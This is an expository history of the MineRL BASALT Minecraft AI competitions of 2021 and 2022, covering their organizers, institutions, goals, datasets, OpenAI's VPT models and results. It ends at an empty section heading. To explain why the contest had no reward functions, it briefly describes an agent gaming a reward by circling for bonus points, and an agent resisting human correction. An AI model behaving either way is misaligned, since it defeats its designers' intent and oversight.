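# The organizers of the MineRL BASALT competition and their institutions, 2021 and 2022

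## What BASALT was and who is named as running it

MineRL BASALT was a research contest in which teams built AI agents to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. The contest ran in 2021 and 2022 in the competition track of NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning. The four tasks were the same in both years: finding a cave, building a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning two animals of the same kind next to a village house, and adding a house to a village in the local style without damaging anything.

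Unusually, none of the contest's tasks had a reward function. A reward function is code that gives an agent points for what it does, and in standard reinforcement learning the agent improves by trying to collect more points. This goes wrong when the agent can earn points without doing what the designer intended. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first contest, gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent discovered that it could keep raising its score by circling forever to pick up bonus items, without ever finishing the race.

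BASALT entrants instead received a paragraph of English for each task, along with recordings of people doing it. The organizers hoped that teams would use learning from human feedback, which means training an AI system from demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts or other human signals. "Feedback" here means any information about what the designer wants, so a recording of someone playing the game counts. Teams did not have to use this approach. In 2021, the organizers accepted almost any method that stayed within limits on computing time and human help and did not extract hidden information from the Minecraft simulator.

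### The waterfall task

The waterfall task was, in short, to "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". The agent started in steep, hilly terrain. In 2021 it carried two buckets of water, some tools for getting around the hills and a snowball. It had to pour the water somewhere suitable, move to a good viewpoint and throw the snowball, which represented taking the picture. In 2022 the agent pressed the escape key instead and had five minutes for the task, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which organizers and leading entrants wrote after the second contest.

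The 2021 organizers wanted judges to consider both whether there was a waterfall and how attractive the picture was. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a picture is "scenic" than one that checks whether the agent has poured any water.

Imitation alone did not solve the problem either. The organizers gave entrants a simple example agent they had trained by behavioral cloning, which means it learned to predict from each image on the screen what a human player did next. On this task it learned to go near waterfalls but usually did not make one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which placing water is a tiny fraction of all the actions. According to AIcrowd's contest page (2021), the agent also had no memory, so when it saw a waterfall it could hardly tell whether it had made the waterfall or the waterfall was part of the landscape.

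Human judges decided how well each agent had done. The organizers recorded videos of the agents in test worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task, and picked the better attempt. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, turned thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each task. The organizers then put the scores for the four tasks on a common scale and combined them.

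These scores are relative to the other agents in the same pool, so they can be compared within a year but not between 2021 and 2022. In 2021 the team KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall, where no other team got above 0.21, and that result alone was enough to put it first overall. In 2022 the organizers also recorded two expert human players. They scored 2.42 and 1.94 on the waterfall, against 1.21 for the winning team, GoUp, so the best agents were still clearly worse than the experts at this task.

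The contest grew from 2021 to 2022, although the number of participants in 2021 is slightly uncertain. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, reported around 300 registered participants, while Milani and colleagues later reported 358 individuals. Both groups reported 271 submissions. The 2022 contest had 446 individuals and 504 submissions.

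### Four organizations

Four organizations come up repeatedly in the contest's records.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, directed in 2021 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The idea for BASALT came from people associated with CHAI, and the center's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists seven CHAI members among those who helped start the competition.

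MineRL is a project with roots at Carnegie Mellon University that built a Minecraft research environment and a dataset of human play. Three of the 2021 BASALT organizers, Brandon Houghton, William Guss and Nicholay Topin, had created the original dataset together. MineRL also ran an older contest, MineRL Diamond, in which agents try to obtain a diamond and, unlike in BASALT, have a fixed reward function. The BASALT organizers call Diamond their sister competition.

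AIcrowd is a company that hosts machine learning contests. BASALT entrants used its platform to register, submit their agents and follow their position on the leaderboard. Sharada Mohanty, AIcrowd's chief executive and co-founder, was a BASALT organizer in both 2021 and 2022.

Houghton and Guss worked at OpenAI in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI supplied Minecraft models that entrants could use as a starting point, which is why the second contest had "Fine-tuning from Human Feedback" in its title. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

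### The organizers in 2021 and 2022

The best documents for comparing the two teams are the 2021 proposal and the 2022 competition program from NeurIPS (2022). Both describe the contest in advance and give every organizer's affiliation. The proposal lists thirteen organizers and the program lists nine.

| Organizer | Affiliation in the 2021 proposal | Affiliation in the 2022 program |
|---|---|---|
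| Rohin Shah | CHAI, UC Berkeley | DeepMind |
| Steven H. Wang | CHAI, UC Berkeley | ETH Zürich |
| Brandon Houghton | OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon | OpenAI |
| Sharada Mohanty | AIcrowd | AIcrowd |
| Stephanie Milani | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon |
| Anssi Kanervisto | University of Eastern Finland | Microsoft Research |
| Cody Wild | CHAI, UC Berkeley | not listed |
| Neel Alex | CHAI, UC Berkeley | not listed |
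| Pieter Abbeel | CHAI, UC Berkeley | not listed |
| Stuart Russell | CHAI, UC Berkeley | not listed |
| Anca Dragan | CHAI, UC Berkeley | not listed |
| William H. Guss | OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon | not listed |
| Nicholay Topin | Carnegie Mellon | not listed |
| Karolis Ramanauskas | not listed | Independent |
| Byron Galbraith | not listed | Seva Inc. |
| Sander Schulhoff | not listed | University of Maryland |

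Between 2021 and 2022, six organizers stayed on the list, seven left and three joined. The largest change was at Berkeley, which had seven of the thirteen organizers in 2021, all at the same research center, and none of the nine in 2022. Five of the seven left the list, while Shah and Wang stayed on it under other institutions. Carnegie Mellon went from four organizers to one. No two organizers in 2022 had the same affiliation.

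Some of this change is only in how people were labeled. Shah had already moved to DeepMind before the first contest began, although the table seems to show him changing employers between the two. The proposal's title page lists him under CHAI, but his biography later in the document describes him as a research scientist at DeepMind who had completed his PhD at CHAI. By the time of the launch, VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* had also credited the contest to researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley. Neel Alex's biography similarly describes him as a recent Berkeley graduate and puts his work with CHAI in the past tense. The seven CHAI names in 2021 are better read as people with ties to the center than as seven current staff.

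Two of the three newcomers in 2022, Ramanauskas and Galbraith, had helped organize the separate MineRL Diamond contest in 2021, according to that year's program (NeurIPS, 2021). The program also lists all six people who stayed with BASALT as Diamond organizers, so eight of the nine BASALT organizers in 2022 had been on the Diamond team the year before. Schulhoff was the only exception. Of the seven people who left BASALT, only Guss, Topin and Wild had been on the Diamond team. The 2022 group therefore seems to have come mostly from people who had worked on both contests in 2021. The lists do not give reasons for the changes, and the seven may have left for different reasons.

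### Why the lists disagree

Sources list the 2021 organizers differently. All thirteen names are on the proposal's title page, on AIcrowd's contest page and in *Participate in the NeurIPS 2021 MineRL Learning from Human Feedback Competition!*, the call for entries that Milani (2021) sent out on the opening day, July 7. The conference program omits Kanervisto, leaving twelve names, and lists Houghton and Guss under OpenAI alone, without Carnegie Mellon. The NeurIPS page for the contest's talk, *BASALT* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), has the same twelve names.

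The proposal also leaves Kanervisto out of its organizer biographies, though his name is on the title page. A plausible guess from these omissions is that he joined after the others had drafted the biographies and sent their names to NeurIPS, and that nobody updated either list. His absence from the conference pages is weak evidence about his role, since he was one of the few organizers who went on to co-write the paper about the 2021 contest.

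That paper is a retrospective, and its sixteen authors include only five of the thirteen organizers: Shah, Wang, Wild, Milani and Kanervisto. The other eleven are the members of the three winning teams, whom the organizers had promised to invite as co-authors.

The records for 2022 disagree in similar ways. The conference page for *Fifteen-minute Competition Overview Video* (Galbraith, Kanervisto and colleagues) lists eight of the nine organizers, omitting Schulhoff. The 2022 retrospective also lists eight, but it includes Schulhoff and omits Wang. Ramanauskas is listed as "Independent" in the conference program but under the University of Bath in the retrospective. The version of the retrospective published under the same title in the competition track's proceedings (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) has 34 authors, four more than the preprint. Both include the same eight organizers,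 so they differ in how many entrants they list as authors. Six of the nine organizers, all but Galbraith, Wang and Mohanty, later wrote *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues), which turned the contest's tasks and data into a permanent benchmark.

Shah and Milani are the only people on all of these team and author lists across both years. This is reasonable evidence that they were involved throughout, but the lists do not show how much work they or anyone else did. For example, the 2021 proposal lists Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, the three professors who had supervised Shah's doctorate, as full organizers. Their biographies in the proposal cover their research, positions and awards but do not mention a job in the contest. They might have shaped the design in long discussions or mostly lent their support.

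Relying on author lists can also leave out organizers. Mohanty was an organizer in 2021 but did not sign that year's retrospective. In its acknowledgments, Shah and colleagues thank him, Shivam Khandelwal, Vrushyank Vyas and other AIcrowd employees for creating the systems that received and evaluated the entries. The contest depended on those systems, but neither Khandelwal nor Vyas is on any of the organizer lists.

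## Setting the aims and leading the contest

Rohin Shah started BASALT because he thought his field lacked good tests. His biography in the 2021 proposal by Shah and colleagues mentions his frustration at the "lack of good benchmarks for preference learning algorithms", which are algorithms that work out what people want from their behavior and choices. Shah studied preference learning for his doctorate at CHAI, and several ideas behind the contest came from papers by his supervisors there.

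### Why the contest began at CHAI

In his weekly Alignment Newsletter, which covers AI alignment research, Shah tied the contest to Stuart Russell's argument in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI systems treat their objectives as certain, although people usually specify them wrongly. An agent that is certain of a wrong objective may pursue harmful subgoals, such as stopping people from correcting it. One way to avoid this is to build systems that keep learning the objective from human feedback.

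The proposal applies this to reward functions. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what the agent should do in every possible situation. Shah and colleagues would rather treat it as evidence, which may be flawed or incomplete, of what the designer wants. The bonus points in CoastRunners, for example, are decent evidence that the designer wants a boat that races well, but they don't capture everything the designer wants. The proposal cites *Inverse Reward Design* for this idea, a 2017 paper whose five authors include Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan.

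If a reward function is only one piece of evidence, designers can add others, even the state of the world before the agent acts. The idea of using that state comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which Shah wrote with Abbeel, Dragan and two others. Roughly, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that they want it to stay intact. The proposal cites a 2020 paper that Dragan co-wrote as a survey of the kinds of feedback.

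Existing benchmarks tested these methods poorly. Researchers usually trained an agent on human feedback in a game or simulation that had a reward function, then checked how much reward the agent earned. But the design of the environment can lead an agent toward the goal even if it has learned nothing about what a person wants. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so an agent trained only to seek out new situations scores well without receiving any reward during training. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, an agent trained with the same reward whatever it did reached 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright is enough to keep collecting points.

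Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so there are fewer hints in the game about which one the designer has in mind. Shah also suspected that researchers were overestimating how well their algorithms worked because they tuned the algorithms' settings against the true reward, which nobody has in a real application or in BASALT.

The organizers also had practical uses in mind. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realizing that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out, but nobody can list in advance every case when an assistant should hesitate. An AI assistant that had learned from feedback could check with Alice whenever a person in its place would. The organizers also hoped to help regulators, who cannot formally define "fair" or "safe" but could require companies to train AI systems to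 match what a reasonable person means by those words. Shah and colleagues concede that learning from feedback does not settle whose judgment to follow when reasonable people disagree.

### The bet on hard tasks

The rules let entrants write their own reward functions or code solutions by hand. A commenter on Shah and colleagues' announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, thought this was a weakness. The commenter could imagine building the waterfall agent without any machine learning, with a massive amount of work, and worried that such solutions would not carry over to harder tasks.

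The organizer who replied was almost certainly Shah, since he mentions having made a related point in the newsletter. He wrote that people in AI safety claim that reward functions are hard to specify, and that if they believe this, they should be able to design tasks where entrants are free to try specifying one and still fail. He was a bit more worried about heuristics, meaning hand-written rules for how to act, but he predicted that these would not be enough either unless a team put in so much effort that learning from demonstrations would have been faster.

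The results went partly against him. In 2021 the winning team, KAIROS, learned to navigate from demonstrations and trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labeled pictures, but hand-coded the remaining steps. The runner-up, obsidian, used imitation alone and averaged 0.61 to KAIROS's 0.67. Shah and colleagues thought that a second round of judging might well have changed the order of the top three teams, so the first contest is weak evidence of which approach was better.

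The 2022 result is harder to dismiss. GoUp won with a score of 0.73, while the second-placed team, which copied actions from similar moments in the human recordings, scored 0.13. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp used hard-coded sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and doors of its houses. Hand-coding seems to have helped a lot, but GoUp also used models trained on human play and labeled images, and it still scored far below the human experts. Shah's claim about reward functions held up better than his claim about heuristics, because neither winning method, as described in the retrospectives, had a hand-written reward function.

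### The seven CHAI members

How much is known about the work of the seven CHAI members varies a lot from person to person.

Shah is the only person with the title of lead organizer, and the proposal gives his Berkeley email address as the contact. He explained and defended the design in public, and he was scheduled to announce the winners at the NeurIPS session in December, according to the AIcrowd contest page.

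Cody Wild and Steven Wang were research engineers at CHAI. Wild had worked on imitation learning and on attacks against reinforcement learning agents, and had published more than 100,000 words explaining machine learning research. Wang had released open-source versions of imitation learning algorithms, and he and Russell were later co-authors of the 2022 paper on "imitation", a software library for such algorithms. When the code for the example agent given to entrants in 2021 stopped working for one of them, Anssi Kanervisto guessed on the AIcrowd forum that a change to "imitation" had broken it. The agent therefore seems to have depended on the library, and Wang may have helped build the agent, but this is only a guess. Wild and Wang both later co-wrote the 2021 retrospective, so they probably did a substantial part of the work.

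Neel Alex, the recent graduate, had researched active learning, in which an algorithm chooses what to ask a person, and how to tell which questions are relevant. His biography includes the hope that the contest would improve learning from human feedback, but does not mention a particular job.

The best-documented contribution of Abbeel, Russell and Dragan is to the ideas behind the contest. Dragan co-wrote all three papers discussed above, Abbeel two of them, and Russell one as well as the book. Dragan was also one of CHAI's principal investigators. This background explains why their names would be on a contest with these aims. It is weaker evidence of what they did in 2021, because the papers and book all came out before the contest.

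Berkeley's ethics board also approved the procedures for recording human players and for having people judge the agents. The approval number begins with "2021-01", which probably means someone at Berkeley applied in January 2021, about six months before the contest opened.

### Shah's two affiliations

Shah was already working at DeepMind when he led the first contest for CHAI, but the AIcrowd page and the 2022 retrospective by Shah and colleagues list only UC Berkeley as his affiliation. In the 2023 benchmark paper *BEDD*, by Milani and colleagues, Shah is the only author listed without an affiliation.

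The most likely explanation is that the 2021 documents name the place where Shah had conceived the contest, where half of his co-organizers were based, and where the ethics approval was granted. DeepMind appears to have played a small part in the first contest. The proposal mentions DeepMind's internal mailing list as one place to advertise for entrants, and Shah reminded newsletter readers that he was giving his own views, not his employer's. This evidence doesn't establish whether DeepMind let him work on BASALT during working hours.

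### Who led in 2022

The records of the second contest don't list a lead organizer. The NeurIPS program lists Kanervisto first, Stephanie Milani second and Shah last. Kanervisto was at Microsoft Research by then, and Milani was still a doctoral student. The contact address had changed from Shah's own to a shared MineRL address.

The order of the names is probably meaningful here, though name order can be misleading. The 2022 list is not alphabetical, and in 2021, the only year with an explicit title, the lead organizer was listed first.

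The 2022 retrospective by Milani and colleagues has a different order. Milani is first, followed by Kanervisto and Karolis Ramanauskas, with a note that these two contributed equally. The other organizers come next, then the entrants, from the winning team to the teams that won only research prizes, and finally Shah. He is probably last because he advised the project as a senior researcher, which is often what last place means in machine learning. It is unlikely to mean that he did the least, since it would be odd to rank the lead organizer of the first contest below every entrant.

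This suggests that Kanervisto and Milani led the second contest together. Kanervisto is named first in the documents about running it: the program, the 2022 proposal as *BEDD* cites it, and *BEDD*'s list of the people who created the data. Milani is named first in the two papers written afterwards. He may have done more of the running and she more of the writing, although a paper's first author did not necessarily lead the contest.

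Kanervisto's posts on the AIcrowd forum show some of his daily work on the 2022 contest. He traced one entrant's failed submission to outdated code, told another when the full dataset would be available, and asked Sharada Mohanty for help with a bug. In one reply he apologized for errors in the introductory track and explained that the main track had been getting more of the attention. He had also answered technical questions during the 2021 contest. The posts do not show whether he did more of this work than his colleagues, because they come from his own profile and he described the team as more active on the chat service Discord.

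Kanervisto and Milani had worked in this way before. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), the paper about the previous year's Diamond contest, lists them as its first two authors. BASALT therefore passed to two people who already knew both contests.

Milani's doctoral supervisor, Fei Fang, was one of the contest's five advisors in 2022. Milani's CV (2024) lists a five-member thesis committee that includes Fang and two other contest advisors, Oriol Vinyals from 2022 and Katja Hofmann from 2021. Milani may have recruited some of the advisors, or she may have got to know her future examiners through the contest. She later worked at New York University's Courant Institute, and she announced on her website that she would join Johns Hopkins University as an assistant professor in 2026.

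Wang's role in 2022 is less clear. The program lists him fifth, now under ETH Zürich, but he is not an author of the retrospective or *BEDD*. However, Milani and colleagues name him in *BEDD* as one of the nine creators of the 2022 data, so he may have helped with the contest but not with the writing.

### What changed under the new leaders

The new leaders kept most of Shah's aims. The 2022 program repeats the hopes about regulation and alignment, and Milani and colleagues refer readers to the 2021 proposal for the wider case. Their main change was to add OpenAI's models, which could already get around in Minecraft, so that entrants could use human feedback to direct them.

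Shah had suggested something similar in 2021. One of his reasons for choosing Minecraft was that YouTube has many videos of it, so researchers could try to build a "GPT-3 for Minecraft", by analogy with OpenAI's language model. OpenAI then did so. In a later comment under the newsletter, a commenter, presumably Shah, wrote that he might have prompted this by discussing the idea with people at OpenAI and MineRL, but that different people had more likely come up with it independently.

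The organizers originally planned to make the tasks harder as algorithms improved. The tasks did not get harder, which is understandable given the 2021 results. Shah and colleagues had found little progress on building a house, and even the best agents were far less reliable than people at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easy task.

### Whether the contest continued

In 2021, the organizers hoped that BASALT would become an annual contest. They still seemed to expect more contests at the end of 2022, when the BASALT session at NeurIPS included *Prospective envisioning with advisors* (NeurIPS, 2022), a panel about the contest's impact and what "future editions" might bring.

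There was almost certainly no contest in 2023. Milani and colleagues published *BEDD* that December, the month of the NeurIPS conference, and described two completed years of competition. A later revival is possible, but they presented a permanent benchmark as the next step and did not plan to add more data to it. They did not explain why the contest stopped.

The move to a benchmark was close to what Shah had wanted from the start. In the 2021 discussion under the announcement by Shah and colleagues, an organizer, probably Shah, wrote that the benchmark was what he was "more excited about in the longer run". A benchmark can rely on researchers to report their results honestly, while a contest needs people to check entries for cheating. He also thought anyone who solved the tasks with special-case heuristics would be embarrassed to publish a paper about it.

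The benchmark departed from the original design on one point. In 2021, Shah had wanted tasks that no program could evaluate, because anyone who had such a program could turn it into a reward function. Milani and colleagues, including Shah, proposed using the judges' past choices to train models that evaluate new agents automatically. They intended the models for quick checks during development and still required human judges for the final evaluation. The departure is limited, because a model that learns to judge waterfalls from thousands of human choices is itself an example of learning from human feedback.

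## Supplying the game, the human play and the starting models

When Shah and his colleagues at CHAI designed BASALT, the MineRL project already had most of what they needed: a version of Minecraft that programs could play, a system for recording human players, a pipeline for receiving agents, a website, and a Discord server where entrants could ask for help. BASALT used all of these in 2021. In 2022 it also got its most important new materials from OpenAI.

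### What MineRL had built by 2021

MineRL built its tasks on Microsoft's simulator, Project Malmo, which lets a program receive what a Minecraft player sees and send back actions. AIcrowd told entrants in 2021 that they did not have to buy the game because Microsoft Research provided a special version through Malmo. Katja Hofmann, Malmo's research lead, was also a BASALT advisor that year.

MineRL recorded human play with its own system. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) describes a public game server that players found on ordinary lists of Minecraft servers. Players consented on a website and installed a plugin, which recorded the messages between their copy of the game and the server. The researchers could use these messages to replay a session and redraw it with different lighting, textures or camera positions, which is not possible with an ordinary video. Players earned in-game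 currency for doing the tasks, so the project could keep collecting data at little extra cost. The first dataset had more than 500 hours of play.

William Guss, Brandon Houghton and Nicholay Topin made this dataset with four others at Carnegie Mellon. Guss then led the first MineRL contest, in 2019. Houghton, Topin and Stephanie Milani helped organize it (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*). Milani was at the University of Maryland and finished her undergraduate degrees that year. She and Topin also helped organize the 2020 contest. The 2019 organizers listed everyone except Guss alphabetically and wrote that they could not estimate contributions in advance, so it is hard to tell who did what. Topin seems to have specialized in the rules later, since Anssi Kanervisto called him "our rules guy" in a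 2021 post on AIcrowd's forum.

Kanervisto competed in MineRL before he became an organizer. His forum profile lists teams in the 2019 and 2020 contests, and *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021), the organizers' paper on the 2020 contest, thanks him for his detailed answers on Discord. BASALT therefore drew one of its future leaders, as well as an audience, from the MineRL community.

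### How BASALT differed from MineRL Diamond

In MineRL Diamond, the agent starts at a random place with no items and has 15 minutes to obtain a diamond. It must first gather wood and make a series of tools, and it gets smaller rewards for these items. Random exploration has practically no chance of success. No team obtained a diamond in the first contest, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so the organizers kept the same task for the second.

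| | MineRL Diamond | BASALT in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One item, a diamond | Four tasks described in English |
| Reward function | Yes | No |
| What entrants had to use sparingly | Practice in the game | Human feedback |
| Methods | Restrictions on building in knowledge of Minecraft | Almost any |
| Human data | A fixed set of recordings | Any feedback that contractors could give, within limits |

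Diamond's organizers set strict rules because they wanted learning methods that would also work outside Minecraft. In 2019 they retrained each entry from scratch for four days, in a version of the game with textures the entrants had not seen. BASALT's organizers wanted to know whether anyone could solve the tasks at all, so they had less reason to restrict the methods.

Sharing resources made sense for both contests. Many Diamond entrants had used imitation learning, a form of learning from human feedback, so they might also want to enter BASALT. Shah and colleagues expected a shared website, forum, technical system and publicity to make each contest more effective. BASALT also gained access to people who already knew MineRL.

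There was a less obvious benefit for BASALT entrants, who could use Diamond's practice tasks to test their algorithms without paying anyone for feedback. In the tree-chopping task, for example, the agent earns one point for each unit of wood. An entrant could use the points to simulate a person choosing between two attempts, with this formula from the proposal:

P(first attempt preferred) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

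R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two attempts, and β sets how reliably the simulated person picks the higher-scoring one. If β is 1 and the first attempt collects two more units of wood, the simulated person prefers it about 88% of the time. An algorithm that cannot learn from these artificial choices is unlikely to do well with real ones.

### OpenAI's part in 2021

In 2021, OpenAI employed Houghton and Guss and was one of the contest's sponsors. It already had an interest in Minecraft. Houghton and Guss co-wrote *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, a 2021 paper on training Minecraft agents, with seven of the other researchers who later built OpenAI's 2022 models. But the 2021 proposal mentions no models or data from the company, so its technical contribution to the first contest seems to have come through its two employees.

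Entrants received 40 to 80 human demonstrations for each task, which the organizers had recorded with the same infrastructure as Diamond's. They also received the behavioral cloning baseline, the simple example agent that went near waterfalls without making them. AIcrowd advertised that entrants could train it in "a couple of hours". The baseline used only the screen image, although three of the four tasks also gave the agent other information.

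The organizers considered their setup for recording demonstrations too complex for public use and did not release it. They suggested that teams wanting more demonstrations write a simple recorder themselves. The images used in training and evaluation also differed slightly, because agents normally trained on low-resolution images, while the organizers shrank high-resolution ones for the evaluation. People could not see the difference, but a neural network might react to it. The organizers guessed that it would not matter much and offered a safer setting that made training two to three times slower.

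### How VPT learned from videos

The internet has an enormous number of Minecraft videos, but they do not show which keys the player pressed. To fill in the missing keypresses, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first paid contractors to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If water appears in front of the player, for instance, the player has probably just emptied a bucket. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on held-out recordings. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online videos with actions, and trained VPT on the result by behavioral cloning, the same basic method as in BASALT's 2021 baseline but with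 far more data.

VPT could chop down trees, swim, cross uneven ground and climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. It was much worse at making things, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on recordings of people building simple houses raised that rate 213-fold.

OpenAI also trained versions of VPT with a reward function. The best one obtained diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 15% and 12%. These results can't fairly be compared with the failures in the first Diamond contest, because pretraining the largest VPT model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, far more computing power than any entrant was allowed. Minecraft agents have since gone further. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap reported in *Training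 Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) that their agent Dreamer 4 had obtained diamonds after learning only from recordings, without practicing in the game.

VPT chose its actions from what it had seen so far, and Baker and colleagues could not ask it to do a specific task. This made it a good match for BASALT, because human feedback was one possible way to tell it what to do. Houghton was the only BASALT organizer among the paper's nine authors, all of whom had worked on the project full time for more than six months. He is the most likely link between the two projects, although Shah had also discussed a similar idea with people at OpenAI.

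### What entrants received in 2022

The new simulator gave agents roughly the same view and controls as a person. To craft an item, for example, the agent now had to open its inventory and move items with the mouse (AIcrowd, *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, 2022). Agents in 2021 had not used these menus.

This change was probably necessary for VPT, whose outputs are keypresses and mouse movements. The simulator may have come partly from OpenAI, since Baker and colleagues released their Minecraft environment with the paper and the VPT code requires the new version of MineRL. Human controls also make the game much harder to learn from scratch. To get one piece of wood, an agent already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. If it has a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step, its chance of success is 1 in 2⁶⁰. A pretrained model was therefore more useful in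 2022 than it would have been in 2021.

The organizers had to adapt VPT for the contest. In its repository for the models, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI credits Kanervisto and others with preparing a minimal version of the code so that BASALT could use the models. The example code for further training could run on an ordinary gaming computer, but it was only a rough demonstration of OpenAI's method.

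Entrants also got a new baseline, made by fine-tuning VPT on the contest's demonstrations with behavioral cloning. It scored −0.32 in the final evaluation, well above a random agent (−1.35) but well below the winning team (0.73).

Milani and colleagues wrote in the 2022 retrospective that the organizers had partnered with OpenAI to release over 600 hours of demonstrations, but the same group counted 361 hours in *BEDD*. The lower number is almost certainly right for the published dataset, since its roughly 26 million frames at 20 frames per second come to 361 hours. The dataset takes up 651 gigabytes, so someone may have confused gigabytes with hours.

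### Who collected and hosted the demonstrations

OpenAI wrote in its repository that "we also collected" the BASALT demonstrations, and the download links there lead to OpenAI's storage. In the contest rules, published in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), the organizers describe the data as their own and add that "this is not the dataset shared by OpenAI", which can give the impression that OpenAI was not involved.

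The best explanation is that the rules were separating recordings of people doing the four BASALT tasks from the contractor play that OpenAI had gathered for VPT, such as chopping trees and making diamond pickaxes. The distinction mattered because the organizers loaded the BASALT data onto the machines that retrained the entries, while any of OpenAI's other contractor data had to fit within a team's 30-megabyte upload limit, enough for about a minute of video at the typical quality of the BASALT recordings.

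OpenAI hosted the BASALT demonstrations and probably also supplied most of the people who recorded them. According to Milani and colleagues in *BEDD*, 20 paid contractors made the recordings between April and July 2022, and three members of the BASALT team added more. All the contractors had already worked on other Minecraft datasets, and their original job advertisement is nearly identical to the first instructions that OpenAI gave its VPT contractors, so the two groups are probably connected.

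*BEDD* names all nine organizers as the dataset's creators and OpenAI as the sponsor of the demonstrations. The evidence best fits a joint effort that used OpenAI's contractors and servers. The documents do not show who managed the contractors from day to day, but Houghton is an obvious candidate because he belonged to both teams.

### From learning in general to fine-tuning

In 2021, the organizers planned to delete any file over 30 megabytes from the leading entries before retraining them, partly to stop teams from using pretrained models. In 2022, they supplied a pretrained model, VPT, themselves. The AIcrowd rules banned other models trained on Minecraft, so VPT was the only large Minecraft model entrants could start from.

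Teams did not have to use the models provided, but the organizers wrote in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS) that they expected teams to fine-tune them. Between the first contest and the second, the main question changed from how people could teach an agent a task to how they could direct an agent that already had general skills.

The effect was visible in the 2022 agents, which, according to Milani and colleagues, could all get around the Minecraft world, unlike those of the previous year. The 2022 agents differed from one another mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted.

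The top three teams all built on VPT, but in quite different ways:

- GoUp fine-tuned VPT to move the agent around. In the animal pen task, separate image models located the animals and a place for the fence, and hand-written code decided when to use each part.
- UniTeam used VPT to compare the agent's current situation with moments in the human recordings. The agent copied the player's actions from the closest match and searched again when the two situations had drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps, which is about six seconds.
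- voggite ran the recordings through VPT once and trained a much smaller model on the results. It gave more weight to rare but important actions, and its members wrote rules for what should follow some of them. After pouring the water, for example, the agent should start climbing down to take its picture.

Going by the three descriptions, only GoUp's method trained VPT itself further, which is what the contest's new title means in the narrow sense. Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, tried learning from people's comparisons of the agent's attempts, which none of the three descriptions mentions. Both won research prizes but scored slightly below the baseline. KABasalt had to work around incompatible software before it could combine VPT with reinforcement learning, so these low scores may partly reflect how hard the methods were to get working in four months. The contest showed that VPT was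 a useful foundation, but it gave much weaker evidence about which kind of feedback directs it best.

### What BEDD preserved

*BEDD*, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, kept the main materials of the 2022 contest available after it ended. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks and 3,049 comparisons of agents by human judges. The judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human, and explained their choices in writing.

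Researchers can use these comparisons to place a new agent against 17 existing players: the top 13 teams, the baseline, a random agent and two human experts. Both experts co-wrote the paper and knew the tasks unusually well, so an agent that scores below them might still match a typical player. The example training code follows voggite's approach of putting a smaller model on top of VPT, because VPT's size makes it difficult to fine-tune. Milani and colleagues also included the contest's introductory task, obtaining a diamond shovel. It requires one more crafting step than the old Diamond task and has a reward function, so researchers can test ideas quickly without human judges.

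In 95% of the recordings, the player ended the game deliberately, which the paper counts as success. This is a rough measure, since one player in the cave task quit after less than two seconds, probably by mistake. In 67 other recordings, a player found a cave and then kept exploring instead of stopping. The paper documents these problems, and the recordings remain in the dataset.

*BEDD* does not include the smaller set of demonstrations from 2021. Its human comparisons are on Zenodo, a public research archive, and have a permanent identifier. Its demonstrations were still on an OpenAI server in 2023 without one, so access to them continued to depend on the company.

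## Hosting, judging and paying for the contest

AIcrowd provided the systems for running and judging the teams' trained agents in both 2021 and 2022. The agents ran on computers that did not belong to the teams, in Minecraft worlds the agents had never seen, and outside judges assessed their performance.

### How an entry got its score

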